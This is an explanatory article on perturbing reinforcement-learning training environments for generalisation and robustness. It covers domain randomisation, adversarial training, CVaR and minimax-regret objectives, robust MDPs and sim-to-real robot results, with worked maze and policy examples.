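# Perturbing the training environment to make reinforcement-learning agents generalise

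## What does it mean to perturb a training environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The environment is usually a simulator, such as a video game or a model of a robot arm. Perturbing the training environment means deliberately changing that simulator while the agent learns. A designer might vary the friction of the floor, push the robot at awkward moments or blur the camera image, expecting that an agent with varied experience will cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

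Perturbation is needed because much research has trained and tested agents in the same environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give two popular test suites as examples, the Atari video games and the physics simulator MuJoCo. They note that agents trained this way often perform badly when the environment changes even slightly.

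### A maze with movable walls

A maze illustrates the main ideas. The agent starts in one cell of a square grid and at each time step tries to move up, down, left or right. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return is

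r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal on the tenth step yields a return of about 0.91, and reaching it on the fiftieth about 0.61. A shorter route therefore earns more. Learning consists in searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. As long as the walls of the maze don't move, the state is the cell where the agent stands. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

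Often the agent cannot see the whole state. If it sees only the cells next to it, two junctions in different corners of the maze may look identical even though the correct turn is different at each. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a function that determines which observation the agent receives in each state. Memory usually helps a policy here, because the agent can then tell the two junctions apart by the route it took to reach them.

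Suppose now that the designer leaves the positions of the walls and the goal open. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze of this kind to introduce the underspecified environment, an environment with free parameters that control its features. Its underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, is a POMDP plus a set Θ of possible parameter values. The next state depends on the parameter value θ as well as on the current state and the action. Choosing a value for every free parameter turns the underspecified environment back into an ordinary POMDP, in this case a single maze with its walls and goal in place. Such a fully specified setting is commonly called a level, and Θ is the level space, the set of all levels that the designer allows. The level space grows quickly with the size of the grid. Even a five-by-five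 grid, where each cell is either wall or floor, has 2²⁵ layouts, more than 33 million, before the goal is placed.

Dennis and colleagues define θ so that it can change at every time step. Their example is a simulated robot on which extra forces act from moment to moment. Kirk and colleagues use a narrower model, the contextual Markov decision process, in which the parameters (the context) change only between episodes. This model can describe a maze layout but not a series of shoves during an episode. In either model, the agent may or may not observe θ. An agent that views a maze from above sees the layout directly, while a walking robot has to infer how slippery a floor is from how its feet slide.

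### Why a few levels are not enough

An agent trained in a single maze can earn the highest possible return by memorising a sequence of moves. A policy that responds to the walls may score the same as one that ignores them, in which case the reward does not favour the policy a person would want. If the designer then moves the goal, the memorised route no longer reaches it.

Training on a few dozen mazes makes this sort of memorisation harder, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy can be optimal on every training level and still be a poor choice for new levels from the same distribution. In their example, a robotic zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that identifies the otter enclosure. In the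 training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so following the map earns the higher return and standard algorithms settle on it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have been better.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty. The task is formally fully observable, because the map determines where the otters are. But an agent trained on a small set of levels cannot read the map reliably, so it is in much the same position as an agent with no map. They call this implicit partial observability. Something similar can happen in the maze. After training on twenty layouts, an agent may recognise each one from its first few cells and walk straight to the goal. It never had a reason to learn a methodical search, which would serve it better in a twenty-first layout.

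The same researchers also built a guessing game from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent names the item in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. On the training pictures, the best policy always gives the one correct label. When the agent misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label at every turn. Reinforcement-learning agents often have to decide what to do after a mistake, whereas an ordinary image classifier does not because it makes only one guess per picture.

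### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

An agent generalises when it performs well in levels it did not train on. Researchers usually measure this as the average return or success rate on a held-out set of levels, and call it zero-shot transfer when the agent gets no further training on those levels. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on where the held-out levels come from.

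An in-distribution test uses levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels. Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, is a standard example. A program generates each level from a numerical seed. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. An out-of-distribution test uses levels from a different distribution. The classic practical example is moving from a simulator to a physical robot, where the real floor, motors and light may not match any of the simulator's settings.

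Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built tests of interpolation and extrapolation into six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each task has a deterministic version, which keeps the physical parameters at their default values. The random version draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around its default at the start of each episode. The extreme version draws from two outer intervals, one on either side of that range. Training an agent on the random version and testing it on fresh draws from the same intervals measures interpolation, or in-distribution generalisation. Testing the same agent on the extreme version measures extrapolation, and represents edge cases that may arise in deployment but that training does not cover.

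Some cases are intermediate. Suppose the agent trains on small mazes with any density of walls, and on mazes of any size with very few walls. A medium-sized maze with a moderate density of walls combines a size and a wall density that the agent has met separately but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test performance, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero but performs poorly on both sets. They also doubt that any method can improve generalisation to every kind of change, because training that prepares an agent for one kind may harm it under another. A claim that an agent "generalises" therefore means little unless its author specifies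 the levels.

### What a designer can change

The most familiar perturbations set a level's parameters once, before the episode starts. For robot simulators, *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) lists visual parameters such as lighting, surface texture and camera position, and spatial ones such as the placement of objects and the robot's starting pose. It also requires randomised scenes to remain physically plausible and the task to remain possible, which would rule out a maze with no path to the goal.

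Kirk and colleagues counted what changes between levels in 55 test environments. The starting state varies in 76% of them, the observations in 53%, the reward in 36%, and the dynamics (the effects that actions have) in 35%. They attribute this pattern partly to engineering effort, because rearranging or repainting a scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

Other perturbations act during the episode. An external force may push a robot at each step, or a draught might carry the agent in the maze one cell sideways. A perturbation of the agent's actions replaces the move it chose with a different one, so that it selects "left" but moves up. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such mismatches in real machines to noisy actuators (the motors that carry out commands), limited power and outright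 breakdowns. A perturbation of observations changes what the agent sees without changing the maze, for example by showing a wall where there is a gap. In practice, such errors usually come from faulty or limited sensors.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that false observations and changed dynamics harm an agent in different ways. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. For example, a phantom wall on the right does no harm to an agent that was going to turn left anyway. A change in dynamics, such as a draught that moves the agent to another cell, alters the situation directly, and every later step starts from there. A programmer can change observations or actions by editing the numbers that go into or out of the policy, but needs access to the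 simulator to change states or transitions.

Schott and colleagues reserve "perturb" for a change to one element of a step, such as an observation, and use "alter" for the resulting change to a component of the decision process. In the wider sense, "perturbation" covers both, and means any deliberate change to the training environment. Schott and colleagues leave out rewards, arguing that the agent uses the reward function only in training, so it poses no robustness problem after deployment. Xu and colleagues include rewards because those in real tasks may differ from those in simulation.

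Another option is to leave the simulator unchanged and change how much weight the learner gives to each outcome. Normally each outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the learner counts bad outcomes more heavily, it learns as though they were more likely. In the draughty maze, an agent that gives triple weight to the episodes in which the wind ruined its route is, in effect, training in a windier maze.

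### Four families of methods

Domain randomisation makes these changes at random. The designer sets the ranges, and the simulator draws a level from them for every episode. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the purpose as making deployment conditions less likely to fall outside what training covered.

Adversarial reinforcement learning adds an adversary, a second learner or search procedure that chooses perturbations to make the agent do badly. In RARL (Pinto et al., 2017), the adversary applies bounded forces to a robot, and the agent and adversary take turns learning. The software library *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes RARL.

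Risk-averse learning changes how much each outcome counts. EPOpt, which Packer and colleagues studied, runs a batch of episodes in randomly drawn levels and learns only from the fraction with the lowest returns. RAMU, a method in *RobustRLlib*, works on single steps. It samples perturbed versions of the next state and applies a risk measure to them, which is a formula that can count bad results more heavily than a plain average does.

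In unsupervised environment design (UED), an automatic procedure selects or builds training levels and adapts them to the agent as it learns. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) observes that basic domain randomisation does not adapt in this way, because its distribution stays fixed regardless of how competent the agent has become.

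These families overlap. Dennis and colleagues, who introduced UED, treat both domain randomisation and adversarial level generation as special cases of it. Some versions of domain randomisation also widen their ranges as the agent improves. The table describes each family in its basic form.

| Family | What changes | Who or what chooses | When | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Parameters of the level, such as layout, friction or texture | Chance, within ranges that the designer sets | At the start of each episode | A high average return over the whole distribution |
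| Adversarial reinforcement learning | Forces, actions, observations or transitions | An adversary that tries to lower the agent's return | Typically at every step | The highest possible return in the worst permitted case (maximin) |
| Risk-averse learning | The weight of bad outcomes | A fixed rule in the learning algorithm | When the agent updates its policy | Better results in the worst fraction of outcomes, often measured by their average (CVaR) |
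| Unsupervised environment design | The level, or the distribution of levels | An automatic procedure that tracks the agent's performance | Between episodes, throughout training | Levels that suit the agent's current ability; in many versions, the smallest possible worst shortfall from the best achievable return (minimax regret) |

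## How does aiming at generalisation differ from aiming at the worst case?

An agent may do well in most new levels and still fail badly in a few. Generalisation is usually measured as an average over levels, so good results in many can outweigh a severe failure in one. Worst-case robustness depends only on the lowest return over a stated set of levels, so success elsewhere does not make up for that failure. Before training starts, the designer has to choose a training objective, the rule that combines a policy's returns across levels into one score. Different objectives can favour different policies even when the levels stay the same.

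### Four objectives

Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ. "Expected" means that luck within a level, such as a draught that sometimes blows the agent off course, averages out. The most familiar objective is the highest mean return:

max over π of E[U(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p

Here p is the training distribution. In basic domain randomisation it is uniform, so every level counts equally. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* that some researchers call this aim "soft-robust" to distinguish it from strict robustness.

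Maximin does without p and scores a policy by its lowest return:

max over π of [min over θ of U(π, θ)]

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It averages a policy's returns over the worst fraction α of levels, and which levels are worst can differ from policy to policy:

max over π of E[U(π, θ) | θ is among the worst fraction α of levels for π]

The mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the lowest return as α shrinks towards zero. EPOpt, which learns only from its worst episodes, has this kind of aim.

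Minimax regret compares the agent with the best that any policy could have done in the same level:

regret(π, θ) = [max over π′ of U(π′, θ)] − U(π, θ)

min over π of [max over θ of regret(π, θ)]

If the best policy for a maze earns 0.9 and the agent earns 0.6, the agent's regret is 0.3. In a maze with no path to the goal, every policy earns 0 and has zero regret, so the maze doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Maximin scores each policy by its lowest return, so that maze would give every policy a score of 0.

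### Three policies in four levels

Suppose a designer has three policies to choose from and four equally likely levels, the last of which is nearly impossible. The designer must pick a single policy, without randomising, and measures regret against the best of the three.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean | Lowest return | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
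| A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |

A has the highest mean return, because its two excellent levels make up for two poor ones. Maximin selects B, the only policy that earns anything in level 4. Minimax regret selects C, which never falls more than 3 short of the best return in any level. The best returns in levels 1 to 4 are 10, 10, 7 and 1. A falls 5 short in level 3, and B falls 7 short in levels 1 and 2.

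With CVaR, the choice depends on α. At α = 1, all four levels count and A wins. At α = 0.5, only each policy's two worst levels count, and C wins with an average of 3.5. At α = 0.25, only the single worst level counts, and B wins. If CVaR counts only part of a level's probability when α is not a multiple of 0.25, the choice changes from A to C as α falls below about 0.92, and from C to B as it falls below about 0.31.

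Maximin selects B only because of level 4, where B scores one point more than C. In each of the other three levels, B scores four points less than C. Without level 4, the lowest returns for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 7, so maximin selects C. The mean still favours A and minimax regret still favours C, so maximin is the only one of the three rules whose choice changes when this nearly hopeless level is removed.

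*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a household version of the problem. A robot must decide whether to look for a bowl that may be in any of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and it is penalised for a failed attempt. The robot should always try if the bowl is never in the locked cabinet, but once the worst case includes that cabinet, always trying is no longer the maximin solution.

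The policy that minimax regret selects can depend on which other policies are available. None of the rules would pick a fourth policy, D, that returns 16 in level 1 and 0 in every other level. But adding D raises the best available return in level 1 to 16, which increases the largest regret to 9 for C and 6 for A, so minimax regret now selects A. The ban on random choice also matters. With the original three policies, deploying A with probability 3/8 and C with probability 5/8 would give a largest expected regret of 1.875, lower than that of any single policy.

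### Decisions under ignorance

These rules are older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists call a choice a decision under ignorance when the person choosing knows the possible states of the world and the result of each action in each state, but not how probable the states are. A designer who knows which levels are possible but not how often each will occur faces this kind of decision.

Dennis and colleagues use John Milnor's terminology to match three training methods to three classical rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which they credit to Laplace and which treats all states as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Training against an adversary that lowers the agent's return corresponds to Wald's maximin principle. Their own method, PAIRED, which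 estimates regret with the help of a second agent, corresponds to Savage's minimax regret. CVaR does not belong on this list because the worst quarter of levels can't be defined without probabilities.

Sources use "minimax" in different ways. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the rule that most decision theorists call maximin. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses "minimax optimal" for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

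The correspondence holds for many more than three rules. One policy totally dominates another if its worst result is better than the other's best. Dennis and colleagues consider rankings of deterministic policies that never place a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and that treat two policies as equal if both always produce the same fixed result. They prove that, with finitely many policies and levels, every such ranking is equivalent to a ranking by average return, as long as the distribution of levels may depend on the policy under evaluation. The distribution for insufficient reason is uniform whatever the policy, while the one for maximin puts all the probability on the policy's own worst level. In principle, then, choosing a decision rule is the same problem as choosing how to generate training levels.

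The choice of rule needs care because policies can tie on their worst return. If a level space contains one maze with no path to the goal, every policy's lowest return is 0, and maximin cannot distinguish an expert navigator from an agent that never moves. Beukman and colleagues describe a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. If level 4 in the example returned 0 for all three policies, maximin would rank them equally, while leximin would select C, whose next-lowest return is 7.

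### The robust Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, the worst-case aim has its formal source in the robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, starts from a practical difficulty. A designer who has only a limited record of what a system did can estimate its transition probabilities, but a policy that suits the estimates may do badly under slightly different ones. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single transition function P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition function that is plausible given the data. The aim is the highest return under the least favourable member of the set:

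max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)]

R(π, P) is the expected discounted return. A simple uncertainty set allows each estimated probability to be wrong by up to some margin, which is smaller for transitions that appear more often in the data. Uncertainty sets usually cover transition probabilities but can cover any parameter of the environment (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*). If each member of the set corresponds to one level, the robust MDP has the same objective as maximin over levels.

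Researchers often picture the worst-case problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy, then an opponent called "Nature" picks the transition function under which that policy performs worst. In the basic model, Nature chooses once and the transition function stays fixed, while the agent can keep reacting to what happens.

This makes memory valuable. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one that always leads to a reward and one that never does. Nature has fixed which is which. Without memory, the agent can do no better in the worst case than choose at random every time. With memory, it chooses at random once, sees the result and takes the rewarding action from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to about 4.3. A policy that is robust in this sense can therefore still adapt, and part of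 its strength may come from working out which level it is in.

Robust MDPs are hard to solve in general. With an arbitrary uncertainty set, merely calculating the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. As *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains, early work on the subject avoided this by assuming sa-rectangularity: Nature may choose the transition probabilities for each pair of state and action independently of all the others. The worst case can then be computed one step at a time. Queeney and colleagues give the rule, which in simplified notation is

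Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[V(s′)]], with s′ drawn from p

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the value of the next state s′. Apart from the minimum over p, this is the standard equation for the value of an action in an MDP.

The assumption can make the worst case unrealistic. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, one friction value applies to the whole floor. A rectangular uncertainty set lets friction vary independently between cells, so the worst-case calculation uses the most harmful value for each cell and prepares the agent for floors that do not exist.

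*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a numerical example that indicates the size of such effects. A policy optimised for the estimated transition probabilities had a worst-case return of 35.63 under an uncertainty set that linked the errors in different states, and 31.51 under one that treated each state separately. Optimising for the worst case of the second set raised the return there from 31.51 to 38.69. The paper cautions that the robust policy may perform worse under other plausible transition probabilities, as B does in the example above.

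### What each objective guarantees

A high mean in training implies a high mean in deployment only if the levels occur in similar proportions. A small change in those proportions could reverse A's lead over C. If level 3 made up more than two-sevenths of deployment (about 29%, instead of 25%) and the other levels remained equally likely, C would earn more on average.

An agent can have a high mean return and still fail on a particular level. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show that an agent trained on randomly placed obstacles could not find the goal in a simple grid of four rooms. Random placement could have produced those walls but was unlikely to, so the agent had too little practice with similar layouts. Because such layouts were rare in training, failing on them would barely have lowered its average training return.

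A maximin guarantee needs no probabilities, because the policy earns at least its worst-case return in every level of the uncertainty set, however often each level occurs. The guarantee does not extend outside the set, so a walking robot that can cope with any friction between 0.5 and 1.0 may fall over at 0.4. According to Lanier and colleagues, a set that is too narrow leaves the agent exposed to conditions that the designer should have expected, while one that is too broad makes the agent overcautious.

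CVaR depends on both the training distribution and α. A policy's CVaR is its lowest average return when the training levels can be reweighted, provided no level's probability is multiplied by more than 1/α. For example, at α = 0.5, C earns at least 3.5 on average as long as none of the four levels makes up more than half of deployment. If level 4 made up more than half, the average could be lower.

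Minimax regret bounds the shortfall in every level of Θ, but the bound can be too high to be much use. Beukman and colleagues give an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a turn earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. No policy can be right in both, so the best it can do is guess, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where the regret is at most 0.9. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and solves no ordinary mazes therefore satisfies minimax regret just as well as one that solves them all.

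All these guarantees hold only for a policy that optimises the objective. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find one, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents at once may not converge.

### When minimax regret ensures success

Dennis and colleagues prove something stronger for tasks in which success and failure are clearly distinct. Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

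- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than any failure.
- The spread of returns within each class is smaller than the gap between the classes, G = S_min − F_max.
- At least one policy succeeds in every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any policy that minimax regret selects will also succeed wherever success is possible.

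Suppose a policy succeeds in every solvable level. In such a level, the best policy also succeeds, so their returns differ by at most S_max − S_min, which is less than G. In an unsolvable level, both fail, and their returns differ by at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than G. The first policy's largest regret is therefore below G. A policy that fails in some solvable level earns at most F_max there, while the best policy earns at least S_min, so the failing policy's regret is at least G and minimax regret will never select it.

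The worked example meets the conditions if returns from 7 to 10 count as success and returns from 0 to 3 count as failure. The gap between the two classes is then 4, and the spread within each is 3. C succeeds in levels 1 to 3, and no policy can succeed in level 4, so minimax regret must select C.

Neither maximin nor the mean has this property, as Dennis and colleagues show with two tables. In the first, one policy returns 0 in both of two levels, while another returns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is one point higher, and so misses the only available success. The second table has five levels. One policy returns 75, a success, in all of them. Five others each return 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Each of these five averages 80 under a uniform distribution, so maximising the mean selects a policy that sometimes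 fails. Changing the distribution cannot fix this, because at least one of the five will always average 80 or more.

The theorem's conditions are strict, however. Suppose that a success earns between 4 and 10 and a failure earns between 0 and 3. Across two levels, one policy earns 4 and 4, and the other earns 10 and 3. The first policy succeeds in both levels but has a largest regret of 6. The second fails in the second level but has a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret selects it.

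Discounting can cause the same problem. Suppose a maze has no draughts, the discount factor is 0.99 and the goal may be as near as one step away. With a limit of 50 steps, successes earn between 0.61 and 1 and failures earn 0, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. With a limit of 70 steps or more, the slowest success earns less than 0.5, so returns vary more among successes than they differ between the slowest success and a failure, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that reaches the goal only half the time, since its expected return may fall between those of success and failure. Nor does it cover the T-mazes, where no policy succeeds everywhere that success is possible.

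### When to train for the worst case

Lanier and colleagues accept average-case training where good average performance is known to carry over to deployment, or the designer can check that it does. They consider regret useful for training a broadly capable agent when the designer has no preference among tasks. They think average-case training can be unacceptable when safety, mission importance or regulation requires good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average, and when the designer cannot test the agent enough beforehand. A failure that lowers the score by 100 points and occurs once in 10,000 episodes lowers the mean by only 0.01. If the failure is a collision with a person, the designer should not use that figure to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

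The other clear reason to aim at the worst case is a hostile opponent. Past frequencies are of little use when someone studies the policy and picks the conditions in which it does worst. An opponent who could impose any of the four levels would choose level 4 against A or C, which would earn 0, whereas B would still earn 1. Regret is a poor guide here, because the opponent benefits from a low return whether or not some other policy would have done better.

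Even against a real opponent, the guarantee depends on how accurately the designer estimates what that opponent can do. If the simulated adversary can block every corridor of a building but the real opponent can block only one, the agent may learn that there is no point in setting out. The agent also has no guarantee against locked doors if the real opponent can lock them but the simulated adversary can only block corridors.

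## Why does training on random variations transfer to new environments?

Domain randomisation aims for a high mean return over a range of levels. Roboticists adopted it for sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy trained in a simulator on a real robot. They train in simulators because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can damage it. But no simulator matches a real robot exactly. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap, and a policy can come to rely on the simulator's errors.

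One way to narrow the gap is system identification, which means measuring the real machine and tuning the simulator until the two behave alike. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as slow and error-prone, and add that simulators leave out some physical effects, such as wear and the play between gears. They instead kept a crude simulator and varied it so widely that real conditions would resemble one more variation.

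### The training loop

In its basic form, domain randomisation works as follows:

1. The designer lists the parameters to vary and sets a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter, which fixes the level θ.
3. The agent plays the episode with its current policy, usually without observing θ.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase its return, using episodes from many different levels.
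5. The simulator draws a new level, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until training ends.
6. The designer deploys the policy without further training.

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish visual randomisation, which changes the look of the scene, from dynamics randomisation, which changes physical properties such as mass, friction and contact forces.

A small simulated experiment shows the typical effect. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies for a four-rotor drone balancing an upside-down pendulum. The first trained with fixed physics. For the second, the simulator rescaled mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The second policy received slightly less reward during training (398 against 428) but more over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics (643 against 440).

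### Early results on real robots

Tobin and colleagues tested the idea on perception rather than control. They used supervised learning, with no policy or reward, to train a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator drew new textures, lights, camera angles and object positions, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and chequered patterns, and were not meant to look realistic.

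The researchers then took 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes on a real table. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Using two of the most reliable detectors, a robot picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

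In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a policy in a simulator with randomised physics. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward was 0 while the puck lay within 7 cm of the target and −1 at every other step. The simulator varied 95 parameters. For each episode, it randomly set the mass of every arm segment to between 0.25 and 4 times its default, and the damping of every joint to between 0.2 and 20 times its default. It also varied the puck's mass and friction and the height of the table. Sensor noise and the delay between actions changed from step to step.

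Peng and colleagues compared policies that differed in their access to information from earlier steps. The policy with memory used an LSTM, a type of neural network that updates an internal state at every step.

| Information available to the policy | Randomised training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and learned memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
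| Current state and the last eight states and actions | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

A policy without memory succeeded in none of ten real trials when trained without randomisation, and in eight of twelve when trained with it. Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with memory, holding one parameter or group of parameters fixed each time. Real-world success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. When they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the policy trained with full randomisation still succeeded 91% of the time.

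Two years later, OpenAI used the approach for a much harder task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation and then had it solve a real cube. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, used a distribution of environments that became steadily more difficult, instead of fixed ranges of variation. They also saw signs that policies with memory had learned to learn, since the policy adapted to the physical hand during a test even though the network's weights stayed fixed.

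### Tolerating variation and adapting to it

Randomisation can help because a policy learns to ignore whatever varies. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this mathematically for images. An observation o(x, e) depends on a relevant property x, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error

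E[ℓ(o(x, e), y)], with x and e drawn independently

where y is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far the network's prediction is from it. If y does not depend on e, a prediction that changes with the texture gains nothing on average. Training therefore favours predictions that stay the same for every texture. Transfer then depends on whether this tolerance extends to real textures that never appeared in the simulator.

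Physical parameters are harder to ignore because the right action often depends on them. A shove that slides a puck 40 cm across one table will slide it only 10 cm across a table with four times the friction. If the target is 20 cm away, no single strength of shove works on both tables. A policy that cannot distinguish the tables has to compromise, perhaps by nudging the puck a little at a time. A policy with memory can shove once, see how far the puck slides and adjust the next shove.

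Peng and colleagues designed their policy to adapt in this way. Earlier researchers had trained a separate module to estimate the physical parameters from recent states and actions, which meant deciding in advance which parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues let the LSTM learn what to remember. During training, they gave the true parameters to the critic, a second network that estimates the value of each action. The policy never received them because they would be unavailable on the real arm.

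Their results favour adaptation but are not conclusive. On the real arm, the policy with memory beat the one without by 22 percentage points, but with so few trials that is only about one and a half standard errors. The signs of learning during tests on the robot hand also favour adaptation. Both explanations can be true, since a robot can ignore the colour of a table while adjusting to its friction.

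### What the theory assumes

Chen, Hu and colleagues formalised the adaptive explanation in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2022). In their model, each episode starts with a random choice of one of M simulators, and the agent is not told which. The policy may use everything it has observed so far in the episode. They define the sim-to-real gap as the policy's regret on the real system.

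Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, restate the result with a tighter bound. Suppose that an episode has H steps and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable from one another, the gap grows no faster than

M³ log(MH)

If they are not, the bound becomes √(M³H log(MH)). Both bounds grow more slowly than H, so in a long enough episode the loss is a small fraction of the achievable return. This fits an agent that spends its early steps working out which system it is in and the rest using that knowledge.

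The assumptions are demanding, because the real system has to be one of the M simulators and the policy has to be optimal for the randomised problem. The bound is also loose for realistic episode lengths. If the omitted constant factor were 1, the first bound with ten simulators would exceed the highest possible return in any episode shorter than about 11,700 steps. Training episodes in the puck experiment had 100 steps. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, add that all the bounds they know of require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas a motor accepts any voltage within its limits.

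### Which variations matter

Most early studies randomised many things together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five factors separately in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They studied a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model learned each of five tasks by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations, so this part of the study concerns varied data for imitation rather than varied levels for reinforcement learning. The table gives real-world success rates averaged over the five tasks.

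| What varied in the demonstrations | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five factors | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. When the table is higher, the arm has to move differently, so the model cannot simply learn to ignore the change. Jin and colleagues suggest that such variation strengthens the link between what the model sees and how it moves. Success rates differed widely between tasks, however, which averages do not show. With all five factors randomised, the robot stacked two bowls in 63.1% of trials but struck a block with a hammer in only 11.5%.

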